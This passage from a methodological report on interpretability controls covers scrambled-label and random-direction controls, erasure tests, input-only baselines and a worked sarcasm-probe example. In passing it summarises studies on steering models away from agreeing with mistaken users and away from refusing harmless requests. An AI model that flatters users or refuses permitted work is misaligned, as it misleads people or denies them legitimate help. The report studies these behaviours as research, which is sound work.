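Subtracting the activations for X from those for X′ removes the question's contribution $\alpha_i$. Fitting these differences gives an estimate of $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, which is scaled to length 1 to give the direction $v$. On held-out questions, the fitted model explained 94–97% of the variation in the differences, so the activations clearly encoded which option the expert had named.

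To test whether the explanation uses this record, Eftekharizadeh either erased the direction, turning $h$ into $h - (h\cdot v)v$, or replaced the component along it with its value from the X′ run. One control was a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations. The other used directions refitted after randomly relabelling the options separately for each training question. Comparing against this second control resembles the comparison used to measure selectivity, but it uses the effects of interventions instead of a probe's accuracies.

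### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect of any model, but it was small. Erasing the cue direction shifted the explanation by 0.28% as much as changing the expert's sentence did, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Erasing the cue direction also had a larger effect than erasing the geometry-matched random direction in all three seeds, again with intervals that excluded zero. A researcher using only that random-direction control would have concluded that the explanation depends on the expert's choice.

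The scrambled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the upper confidence limit for this share be below 50%, so the claim failed. The cue direction was still significantly better than the scrambled one in two of the three seeds, so part of the effect may be specific to the cue.

A network with two relevant coordinates shows how fitting can produce an effective direction without the variable. Suppose the first coordinate holds the model's confidence, which later layers use, and the second records whether the expert named A or B, which later layers ignore. In four training questions, switching the expert's choice from A to B changes the activations by

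$$(2,1),\quad (2,1),\quad (2,1),\quad (-2,1).$$

1. With the correct labels, the average difference is (1, 1). This direction predicts the expert's choice through the second coordinate. Erasing it also changes the confidence, so the explanation changes.
2. Swapping the labels on the first two questions reverses the signs of their differences. The average is now (−1, 0), which contains no information about the expert's choice. Erasing this direction removes the confidence entirely.
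3. A random direction among thousands of coordinates barely overlaps with either of these two, so erasing it does almost nothing.

The cue direction therefore beats the random one even though the network does not use the cue. The scrambled direction works because the procedure builds it from the same differences, which vary mostly in confidence.

Erasing $v$ has the same effect as erasing $-v$, but adding $v$ to the activations differs from adding $-v$. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested added directions across four models and seven behaviours, such as refusing requests. The fitted directions raised the probability of the intended choice by 12.4 percentage points on average. Directions from shuffled labels had an average effect close to zero, as did random directions with the same length or the same effect on unrelated text. These averages are good evidence against a generic disturbance,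 but these control directions are as likely to point one way as the other, so strong effects can cancel. The comparison therefore also has to include the spread of the controls' effects.

### Matching away the real effect

Scrambling the labels can also leave the real direction in the control. Consider a version of the example in which later layers do use the second coordinate and all four differences are (0, 1). However the researcher swaps the labels, the average is either zero or a multiple of (0, 1). After rescaling, any nonzero average matches the true direction, possibly with the opposite sign, so erasing it reproduces 100% of the effect even though the effect is real.

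Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this overlap for directions that make a model less likely to agree with a mistaken user. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of the average difference, the cosines between scrambled directions and the real one have a standard deviation of approximately

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}.$$

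In the example with four identical differences, $A = 1$. Collecting more pairs does not necessarily help, because the scrambled average shrinks along $u$ as fast as it does overall.

For Qwen3-14B, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for ordinary random directions. A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues conclude that the overlap doesn't by itself invalidate the significance test, but it limits which alternatives the test can distinguish. They recommend publishing the cosines, which can be computed from the stored activations alone.

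The same overlap could affect the result for Llama-3.2-3B. With up to seven options, the differences $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$ lie in a space of at most six dimensions, which accounts for about 95% of the squared size of the measured differences. The scrambled directions are combinations of these measured differences, so they should lie mostly in the same space. Erasing them can therefore remove information about the expert's choice even though their labels are wrong.

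How much this matters depends on how evenly the space is filled. If all six dimensions were equally strong and the explanation responded only to the true direction, erasing a scrambled direction would produce, on average, about a sixth of the effect of erasing the true one. The observed 61–76% is far higher, which favours Eftekharizadeh's interpretation. But if one or two options dominate the differences, the scrambled and true directions could overlap much more. The cosine between them would help distinguish these cases.

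Donor controls carry a similar risk. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares donor prompts with controls that follow the same rule but contain different random tokens, and requires the original donor to do better. This is a sensible test for token-specific information, but a component that carried only the abstract rule would fail it because both donors would work equally well.

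### Edit sizes and the one result that passed

Directions of equal length do not produce equal changes. If the activations are (10, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 10 and erasing (0, 1) removes only 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of every edit. These are the median sizes for the control directions, relative to the cue direction:

| Model | Erasing, scrambled labels | Erasing, random direction | Replacing, scrambled labels | Replacing, random direction |
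|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79–1.10 | 0.79–1.10 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5–1.7 | 3.3–3.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83–1.04 | about 1.9 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88–1.23 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.36–0.39 | 0.08–0.09 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction made edits about the same size as the cue direction's, so larger edits do not explain its success. In Qwen3-8B, erasing the controls had larger effects than erasing the cue direction, but it also made larger edits.

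Replacement always favoured the cue direction. This is unsurprising, because the cue direction is fitted to the difference between the X and X′ activations, and the replacement edit is exactly that difference.

The only result to pass came from replacement in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. The effect was only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the expert's sentence. It exceeded both controls in all three seeds, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16–23% of it. But the cue direction's edits were almost three times as large as the scrambled direction's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise the scrambled direction's share to roughly 40–65%, a range that includes the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale anything after seeing the result, and reported both the pass and the difference in edit size.

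Even with equal edits, switching the expert from X to X′ would also make the expert disagree with the stated answer. The explanation might reflect that disagreement, regardless of which option the expert named.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

A failed control means that one intervention, at one place and strength, did not provide evidence that the explanation uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh therefore allows only the conclusion "not established". The explanation could use the cue through a different direction, a nonlinear code or other components. The edit also changed activations at only one position, so later positions could still draw on the expert's sentence, which remained in the prompt.

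Erasing one direction may not remove the variable even from the activations it edits. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example where the activations store the same yes-or-no value twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe reads the first copy, and the researcher erases it, leaving $(0, y)$. If the model reads the first copy, its performance collapses although the value is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change although it needs the value. Neither result shows whether the model could perform the task without the value.

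Fitting a new probe after the erasure tests whether the information is still there. Jiang did this for small networks trained on formal tasks, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In a network that tracked whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones, for example, accuracy was 0.987 before the erasure and 0.988 with the new probe. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a drop in accuracy after erasing a learned direction, and this result needs the same check. Its control erased a direction fitted to permuted labels, which left the probe's performance largely unchanged. This shows that erasing just any direction does not cause the drop, but not that the information has gone.

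Jiang instead fitted a probe, erased its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been erased. Erasing all these directions from the running model is a better test of necessity. The control erases a random subspace of the same dimension, because removing many arbitrary directions also damages the model.

On the odd-or-even task and a task that requires tracking the order of three objects, erasing a single direction reduced the model's advantage over chance by at most 4.9%. Erasing the whole subspace reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces. In one training run of the remaining combination, the model kept its full advantage even though linear probes could no longer recover the value.

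The random-subspace control becomes less informative as the subspace grows. In the task of tracking bracket nesting depth, the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size also caused losses of 31–64%. The comparison was much clearer for the transformer at 32 dimensions, where removing the procedure's subspace caused a loss of 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace.

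A random subspace also controls only for the number of dimensions, not for the fitting procedure. Running the whole procedure on scrambled labels would control for both, but with 100 of 128 dimensions, the scrambled and real subspaces would overlap almost completely. The control would then reproduce the effect being tested, so it makes sense only for small subspaces.

### Tightening the nulls in biological models

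*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how findings change as the controls become stricter. Kendiukhov used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, models trained on gene activity in single cells. Many were about whether the distances between genes inside a model reveal which genes regulate which.

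The weakest null shuffled the features that represent each gene. Others permuted the labels that mark which gene pairs are regulatory, or gave each gene new neighbours while preserving how many it had. A stricter null controlled for co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells, by grouping pairs by co-expression and number of neighbours and permuting the labels only within each group. The strictest test required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null family.

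About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had at least directionally positive results. Roughly 27 survived their primary null, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest test. At least 15 hypotheses had sizeable raw effects that disappeared under strict controls. One showed an AUROC gain of 0.112 for identifying regulatory pairs, among the largest effects in the study, but passed in only one of six combinations of tissue and data split.

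Larger effects were sometimes less robust. The study's strongest finding linked groups of nearby genes to whether a regulator activates or represses its targets. Adding more biological annotations raised its AUROC improvement from 0.094 to 0.134, but the finding went from passing the null in every tissue-and-split group to passing it in none. Kendiukhov attributes this to a correlation between the added annotations and the structure that the null preserved.

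In lung tissue, the arrangement of genes also had significantly more loop structure than shuffled features did in 11 of 12 layers. When the null was rewired neighbours instead, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result seems to suggest the opposite, since the rewired graphs had different neighbours and the real graphs still did not have significantly more loop structure.

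Matching on co-expression roughly halved the advantage of one distance measure, from 0.017 to 0.008, and left it significant in only one of three tissue datasets. Kendiukhov infers that much of the original advantage came from co-expression rather than regulation. But when one gene activates another, the two tend to be active together, so co-expression is partly a consequence of regulation. Matching on it therefore removes some of the real effect along with the confounder, and the size of the drop is not enough to tell how much of each was removed.

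## Choosing controls by the failure they can detect

Kendiukhov's control for co-expression removed part of the real effect along with the bias. A full shuffle of a probe's labels has the opposite problem, because it removes the bias along with the effect. A researcher can avoid both problems by naming the suspected error before looking for a control that shares it, as epidemiologists do. Interpretability researchers have no agreed translation of epidemiology's control exposures and control outcomes. The translation in this report extrapolates from the epidemiological definitions, and the table of failures and the worked example are also new analysis, not published results.

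### Interventions

In an intervention study, the exposure is the edit to the activations, and the outcome is the behaviour that might change. A control exposure is an edit to a direction or component that cannot carry the variable being studied. A control outcome is a behaviour that this variable should not affect but general damage to the model would.

The usual control exposure is a random direction of the same length, which is easy to outperform. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions that push a language model towards a particular task. In Qwen, the direction for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.544, against 0.175 for a random direction. But three non-random comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the intended task. In Llama, the intended direction had an effect of 0.824,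 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085.

Directions of equal length can disturb a model unequally, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction until they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They set the strengths without looking at the behaviour under study. The matched random directions still had 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73%. Outperforming random directions is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found *the* direction for a concept. For sets of features, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) draws random sets with the same number of features, distribution over layers and eligibility rules as the set being tested.

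Control outcomes are less common. Luo and colleagues steered models away from agreeing with mistaken users. A direction that simply makes a model contradict users would also score well on that measure, so they tested each fact with a user who was right as well. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four combinations of model and measure, but in three it lowered the score with correct users, which suggests that it made the model contradict users in general. In the fourth, the score with correct users rose considerably. A strict control outcome would not change at all, but a direction that promotes the truth could reasonably raise this score too. Luo and colleagues required only that the score not fall by more than a fixed margin, which seems the right no-effect condition here.

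Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call such behaviours control properties and distinguish them from general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic. If steering is meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, the control property is that the model still refuses dangerous ones. This is a better control outcome than arithmetic because the suspected error is more likely to affect it too. Steering mostly preserved these refusals on plain harmful requests but made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round their safeguards. A control outcome measured under one condition can therefore miss failures under another.

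Researchers can also combine the two designs. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires a direction for one concept, such as Paris, to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuits, extends this to a grid in which the researcher removes each circuit in turn and measures every task. If removing the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) lowers the score on that task by 60 points and the score on Greater-Than by 55, the circuit is probably a bottleneck for many tasks. If the scores fall by 60 and 5 instead, and removing the Greater-Than circuit has the opposite pattern, general damage is a poor explanation for either result. Two tasks can legitimately share components, however, so a large effect on the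 second task justifies further investigation but doesn't prove damage.

### Attribution and probing

The right control for a saliency map depends on the claim. If the claim is about what the network learned, the exposure is its training, and an untrained network can serve as the control exposure. The control outcome could be the score for an unrelated class, such as "teapot" for an image of a heron. If the map for "teapot" marks the heron as clearly as the map for "heron" does, the method's output does not depend on the class.

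If the claim is that certain pixels influenced the output, the control exposure must be a part of the input that cannot influence it. A researcher can guarantee this by blanking out a patch of every image just before it enters the network, then computing the importance map for the original image. Any importance assigned to the patch is then false. Plain gradients would pass this test automatically, but an edge detector would not. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for studies of training data. Researchers insert some random signals into the training data and hold back others, and the expected match between the model's output and a held-back signal is exactly zero.

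A probe changes nothing in the network, so the terms "exposure" and "outcome" apply less directly. The closest equivalent is to treat the activations as the exposure and the labels as the outcome. A control exposure then replaces the activations with something that lacks the network's learned computation, such as a random network's activations or the text itself. A control outcome replaces the labels with random labels for each word, or with labels for another property that has equally strong surface cues.

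Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies a related test to finished predictors. An algorithm for university admissions should predict success better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as an applicant's race. Coston compares this second outcome to a placebo or negative control, and first recalibrates the predictions for each outcome so that a difference in how common the outcomes are does not decide the result. The same test would work for a probe meant to detect sarcasm. The researcher scores the finished probe against labels for negative sentiment, and if it predicts those just as well, there is little reason to call it a sarcasm probe. Failing to show a difference is inconclusive, because the test may have missed it.

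### The two conditions applied to shuffled labels and random networks

Shuffled labels fail the shared-bias condition when the suspected error is reliance on surface cues. Randomised networks can fail both conditions. They keep information about the input, so a positive result on one may be correct, and they lose biases that training creates. Suppose a trained network records the topic of every message clearly, and most of the sarcastic messages in a dataset are about late deliveries. A sarcasm probe could then succeed by reading the topic. If the topic is harder to read from a randomised network, the probe will do worse there, and the gap will look like evidence that the trained network represents sarcasm.

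In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add clinical features, such as irregular pigmentation, to pictures of skin lesions, and measured how much the output of melanoma classifiers changed. As a negative control, they trained a classifier on permuted labels. Its largest response was 0.023 times that of a typical melanoma classifier, far below the limit of 0.25 they had set in advance. But the control's output hardly varied between images. When they divided each classifier's response by the normal variation in its output, the ratio rose to 0.47.

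Rahman and colleagues then trained 17 more classifiers on permuted labels. Their significance test flagged 13% of the effects in the resulting 18 null classifiers as positive, because it wrongly treated generated images, rather than classifiers, as the independent units. Four of the 18 would have met the rule for recognising a pigmentation detector. The melanoma classifiers' average response to pigmentation, 1.01 in rescaled units, still exceeded the null classifiers' 95th percentile of 0.88, but by a much smaller margin than the first control had suggested.

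### Controls and the failures they detect

The earlier experiments involve seven kinds of failure. A method may return nearly the same result whatever the model's weights (insensitivity to the model), or be able to fit almost anything (excess capacity). The labels may correlate with something simple, such as length (surface cues), or the data may have regularities that any network passes on (input structure). An edit may harm the network in general (generic damage). The researcher may have reported the best of many attempts (selection), and several explanations may fit the evidence equally well (non-uniqueness).

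| Control | Detects | Misses | Can falsely flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Insensitivity to the model, input structure, excess capacity | Surface cues that training makes easier to read | Correct claims about which inputs matter |
| Labels shuffled across examples | Excess capacity, on the fitting data | Surface cues, input structure | Very little |
| One random label per word | Excess capacity for memorising words | Surface cues other than word identity | Networks that record words clearly |
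| Input-only baseline | Surface cues, input structure | Excess capacity, generic damage | Properties that the network represents and the words also reveal |
| Matched property | Surface cues and excess capacity, as far as the match goes | Unmatched cues | Real properties, if the network also represents the control |
| Random directions or components of matched size | Generic damage | Selection, excess capacity | Real effects, if the random set is so large that it includes the target |
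| Directions fitted to scrambled labels | Generic damage, excess capacity | Surface cues | Real effects, if the scrambled and true directions overlap |
| Control behaviour | Generic damage | Damage limited to the target task | Genuine side effects of the variable |
| Whole analysis rerun on null cases | Selection | Non-uniqueness | Whatever the null case itself would flag |
| New search with the first explanation blocked | Non-uniqueness | Alternatives that share parts with the first | Backup components that normally do nothing |

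The last row is not a negative control, because a case where every explanation is wrong cannot reveal that several are right.

Selection requires the most discipline, because the control has to include every choice the researcher made. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the strength of a convincing result by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{convincing} \mid \text{claim true})}{\Pr(\text{convincing} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

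A negative control estimates the denominator of $\Lambda$, the rate at which false claims look convincing. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, a true claim looks convincing 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so $\Lambda = 45$. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance that a false claim looks convincing at least once is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, and $\Lambda$ falls to 2.7. A control that covers only the final analysis would still give 2%. Kamitani and Shirakawa write about scientific results produced with generative AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a search over layers or circuits. *Why2Speak* (2026) prevents one form of the problem by choosing each probe's layer using only the training data.

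A study with several controls can still leave a failure untested. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person in a story deserved no, low, medium or high blame or responsibility. They probed for five factors that affect human judgements, such as whether the person acted intentionally, and compared the probes with controls that used shuffled labels, random projections of the activations and word counts. They then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction or a direction from a shuffled-label probe. At 60% and 80% of the way through the network, the directions for intention and obligation moved the judgements as predicted in all five models.

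Yu and colleagues made these edits at the position where the model chooses its answer. People who act intentionally usually get more blame, so a probe for intention could partly be detecting the answer "high", and adding its direction would then promote that word. Neither control direction would have this problem. Yu and colleagues removed what each direction had in common with the probes for the other factors, which may help. A more direct check would be a control outcome with the scale reversed, such as asking how innocent the person is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* did something similar by swapping the meanings of the answer labels. The unedited models followed the new meanings, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match, and part of it still applied to the same literal label.

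### Baselines that read only the input

An input-only baseline gives a simple classifier the same text and labels but no activations, and it often does surprisingly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions by the kind of thinking they require. The probe was 90% accurate, compared with 73% for word counts alone and 16.7% for guessing. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe recognised emotions with 63.6% accuracy, while guessing would give 10.0% and a shuffled-label control gave 10.6%. Word counts gave 54.6% and the model's initial token embeddings 54.5%, so more than four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing did not require the model's later layers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found an even smaller gap in Gemma, with word counts within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC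 of the probe.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the strongest baseline that has no access to the activations. The rule is a good default but slightly too strict, since a model can represent a property that its input also reveals. It is also too lenient, because a probe may beat word counts only by making better use of the same words. The rule also compares the baseline with the probe's best layer, which favours the probe unless the researcher chose that layer on separate data.

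The baseline should be given all the text the model has read or written up to the point where the probe is applied. In *Why2Speak*, probes for a model's decision whether to intervene were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model had reasoned, but far better afterwards. The paper concludes that the model comes to represent additional information about the decision while it reasons. But the text classifier was given only the prompt. If the written reasoning already reveals the decision, a classifier that was also given the reasoning might perform as well as the probe.

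In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Anthropic researchers (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to tools for interpreting much larger models. They collected transcripts in which a language model did something unexpected, such as making an odd coding error. An automated investigator edited the prompts and ran the model 30 times on each version to see how often the behaviour occurred. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It was given either the transcript alone or the transcript and five calls to a tool that reads the first model's activations. The three tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

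None of the tools worked better than reading the transcript, across two target models, three families of predictor and various attempts to get more out of the tools. The tools sometimes helped, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually included both the behaviour and the prompt feature that might have caused it, but so did the transcript, and the outputs almost never stated that one caused the other.

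Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools may work better on sophisticated ones such as deception. All three tools had also helped investigators in earlier tests on fine-tuned models, which serves as a rough positive control. Still, the result weakens causal claims that rest on such tools alone. Anthropic uses similar tools in the system cards it publishes with its models, but most case studies in those cards lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tools added. A further control would give the predictor tool outputs from an unrelated transcript. If those lowered its accuracy and the real outputs did not, the real outputs would contain useful information, even if the transcript already contained it.

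### A probe for sarcasm

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a language model works out whether a customer's message is sarcastic, beyond recording which words it contains. Half the messages are sarcastic, and a linear probe classifies new messages with an accuracy of 0.86. The researcher then runs four controls:

| Control | Accuracy | Probe's advantage | What the advantage supports |
|---|---|---|---|
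| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.36 | The activations and labels are related |
| Random network | 0.74 | 0.12 | Training contributed something |
| Words alone | 0.80 | 0.06 | The probe does better than word counts |
| Matched property | 0.83 | 0.03 | The probe does better than on a property that depends only on words |

A probe on the random network scores lower than one on the words alone because the network's layers scramble the words, and a linear probe with limited data cannot fully recover them. The random network is therefore the easier baseline to beat here, although it takes more work to run.

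To make the matched property, the researcher picks a list of related words, such as terms for the weather, and labels each message by whether it contains any of them, so the label depends only on the words present. The researcher adjusts the length of the list and the choice of messages until half of them have the label and a word-count classifier scores 0.80, as it did for sarcasm. The probe still scores 0.83, because a trained network gives related words similar activations. A probe trained on messages containing "drizzle" can detect "sleet" even if that word was not in the training messages, while a word-count classifier cannot.

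Half of the probe's apparent gain over words alone could therefore come from this grouping of words. The remaining 0.03 is the best single estimate of what the network adds for sarcasm only if grouping helps equally with both properties. Epidemiologists make the same assumption when they subtract a control outcome.

One matched property is not enough to test that assumption, so suppose the researcher makes 40 of them from different word lists and repeats the whole analysis for each. The accuracies average 0.83, and after allowing for sampling error they have a spread of 0.02. With 2,000 test messages, the standard error of the sarcasm probe's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14/2000}$, or about 0.008. Schuemie's calibration formula then gives

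$$z = \frac{0.86 - 0.83}{\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.008^2}} \approx 1.4,$$

for a p-value of about 0.16. Treating the words-alone score of 0.80 as a fixed standard would have given 0.06/0.008 = 7.5, which looks overwhelming. More test messages would not help much, since the calibrated score could never exceed 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. If the controls' spread had been 0.01, however, the score would have been about 2.4 and the p-value about 0.02.

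A simple count gives a similar answer without assuming a bell curve. If three of the 40 control properties reach 0.86, the one-sided p-value is (1 + 3)/(40 + 1), or about 0.10. With 40 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/41, or about 0.024.

Calibration is valid here only if the bias for sarcasm is like one more draw from the biases of the 40 controls. This requires several things:

- The controls must have the same class balance, number of examples and words-alone accuracy as sarcasm, and the researcher must choose them before seeing how the probe does on them.
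- The words in each list must be about as closely related as the words that mark sarcasm. Lists of unrelated words would gain less from the grouping, and the sarcasm probe would beat them too easily.
- The network must not work out anything else that predicts a control label. A list of insults would be a poor choice, because the network may recognise that a message is hostile.
- The lists should not overlap much, or 40 controls will provide much less information than 40 separate ones.

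Even forty sets of shuffled labels could not reveal confounding, because shuffled labels are unrelated to the confounders. The last digits of zip codes would fail as a control in a study of diet for the same reason. Even a clear success against suitable controls would show only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

### Positive controls

A test can miss an effect because it isn't sensitive enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* checked its ablation test for this problem after the test found the predicted effect in fewer than half of the labelled autoencoder features. As positive controls, the paper used directions computed from the gradient of a token's score, which should strongly affect the prediction of that token. In the two Pythia-160M configurations, the test detected 90% of these directions but found the predicted effect in only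 40% of the labelled features. Weak sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain all the missing effects in these configurations, unless real features have much smaller effects than the gradient directions.

In the two Pythia-410M configurations, the positive controls often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not validate the test. But 42% and 58% of the labelled features in those configurations showed the predicted effect, so the positive controls may be at fault.

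Rahman and colleagues give a clearer case of a faulty positive control. They trained classifiers to each detect a single clinical feature and checked whether their image-editing audit identified that feature. For blue-whitish veil, they trained a classifier on the images with the highest and lowest veil scores. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The audit failed the test because it found that the classifier responded much more to vascular structures than to veil.

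TCAV, which measures a classifier's sensitivity to a direction separating images with a concept from random images, passed the same test. But its success was circular, because its example images came from the same veil scores and so had the same confounding. The method that this faulty control rejected may have been right.

Rahman and colleagues then built 16 better controls for four other features by pairing images that differed in the target feature but were similar in the remaining six. The audit identified the target in all 16, and TCAV identified it in 11. The audit also passed all 12 controls built with a second model's labels for three of the features. Veil had no matched control because the image generator's setting for veil did not mainly change the veil, so a flaw in the audit may partly explain its failure on that feature.

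A positive control should also be about as hard to detect as the effect under study. Luo and colleagues found that steering a model to continue English text in French passed their strict test in two models. This shows that a direction can pass, but a change of language is easy to detect. To support a negative conclusion, they recommend implanting directions with known degrees of alignment and reporting the weakest alignment that the test detects. In the sarcasm example, the researcher could add a weak artificial signal to the activations of the messages with one control label and increase it until the calibrated result became significant.

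### What to report

Bots and colleagues provide checklists that both authors and reviewers can use. Most of what their guidance asks for has a direct equivalent in interpretability:

| In an epidemiological study | In an interpretability study |
|---|---|
| The suspected bias and its expected direction | For example, "word cues raise the probe's accuracy" |
| The reason for choosing each control, under both conditions | Why the control cannot carry the variable, and how the suspected error reaches it |
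| The number of controls, and which to trust most if they disagree | The same, fixed before the results |
| What will count as a null result | The smallest advantage over the control that would support the claim |
| The power of the control analysis | The number of null models or directions, and the lowest p-value they allow |
| The assumptions behind any correction or calibration | The same, with the original and calibrated results side by side |
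| Designs or data sources that the controls ruled out | Layers, models and methods abandoned after a failed control |

The row on power matters because studies often use few null models or directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions in each of three families. After correction for three comparisons, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. Their final test used 320 directions per family. Raj drew only 20 directions for each control and sensibly treats the comparison as descriptive, not as a significance test. With 18 null classifiers, the melanoma study could not produce a p-value below 1/19, or about 0.053.

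Interpretability studies need to report some details that epidemiology studies do not. Researchers should state what they put in place of any activations they removed, as *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends. For fitted directions, they should also report the edit sizes and the cosines between the fitted and scrambled directions.

### Badly built controls

Sometimes no clean control exists. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the case where the surface features come from the target itself, which makes it hard to remove the target while keeping the surface. For example, exaggerated praise is part of how people express sarcasm, so a set of messages matched on exaggerated praise may contain little of the sarcasm that the researcher wants to study. They suggest using several imperfect controls and checking how far the results agree. This works best if the controls have different faults, because five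 word lists with the same weakness will give the same wrong result.

Controls can also contain their own cues. Suppose the researcher asks a language model to rewrite each sarcastic message as a sincere one. The rewritten messages may be longer or more polite, and a probe could separate the two sets by style alone. An input-only baseline would usually detect these differences, so it is worth running on the control data as well as the original data.

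A control's result also depends on the test data. A sarcasm probe may beat its matched properties on new messages from the same customers, but not on messages from new customers or on product reviews. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want researchers to state which null case they used and how much the test data differed from the fitting data.

A researcher can test a control before relying on it by planting the error it is supposed to detect. In the sarcasm data, the researcher could add the word "honestly" to 90% of the sarcastic messages and 10% of the others. The accuracy of both the probe and the words-alone baseline should then rise to at least about 0.90. The accuracy with shuffled labels will stay at 0.50.
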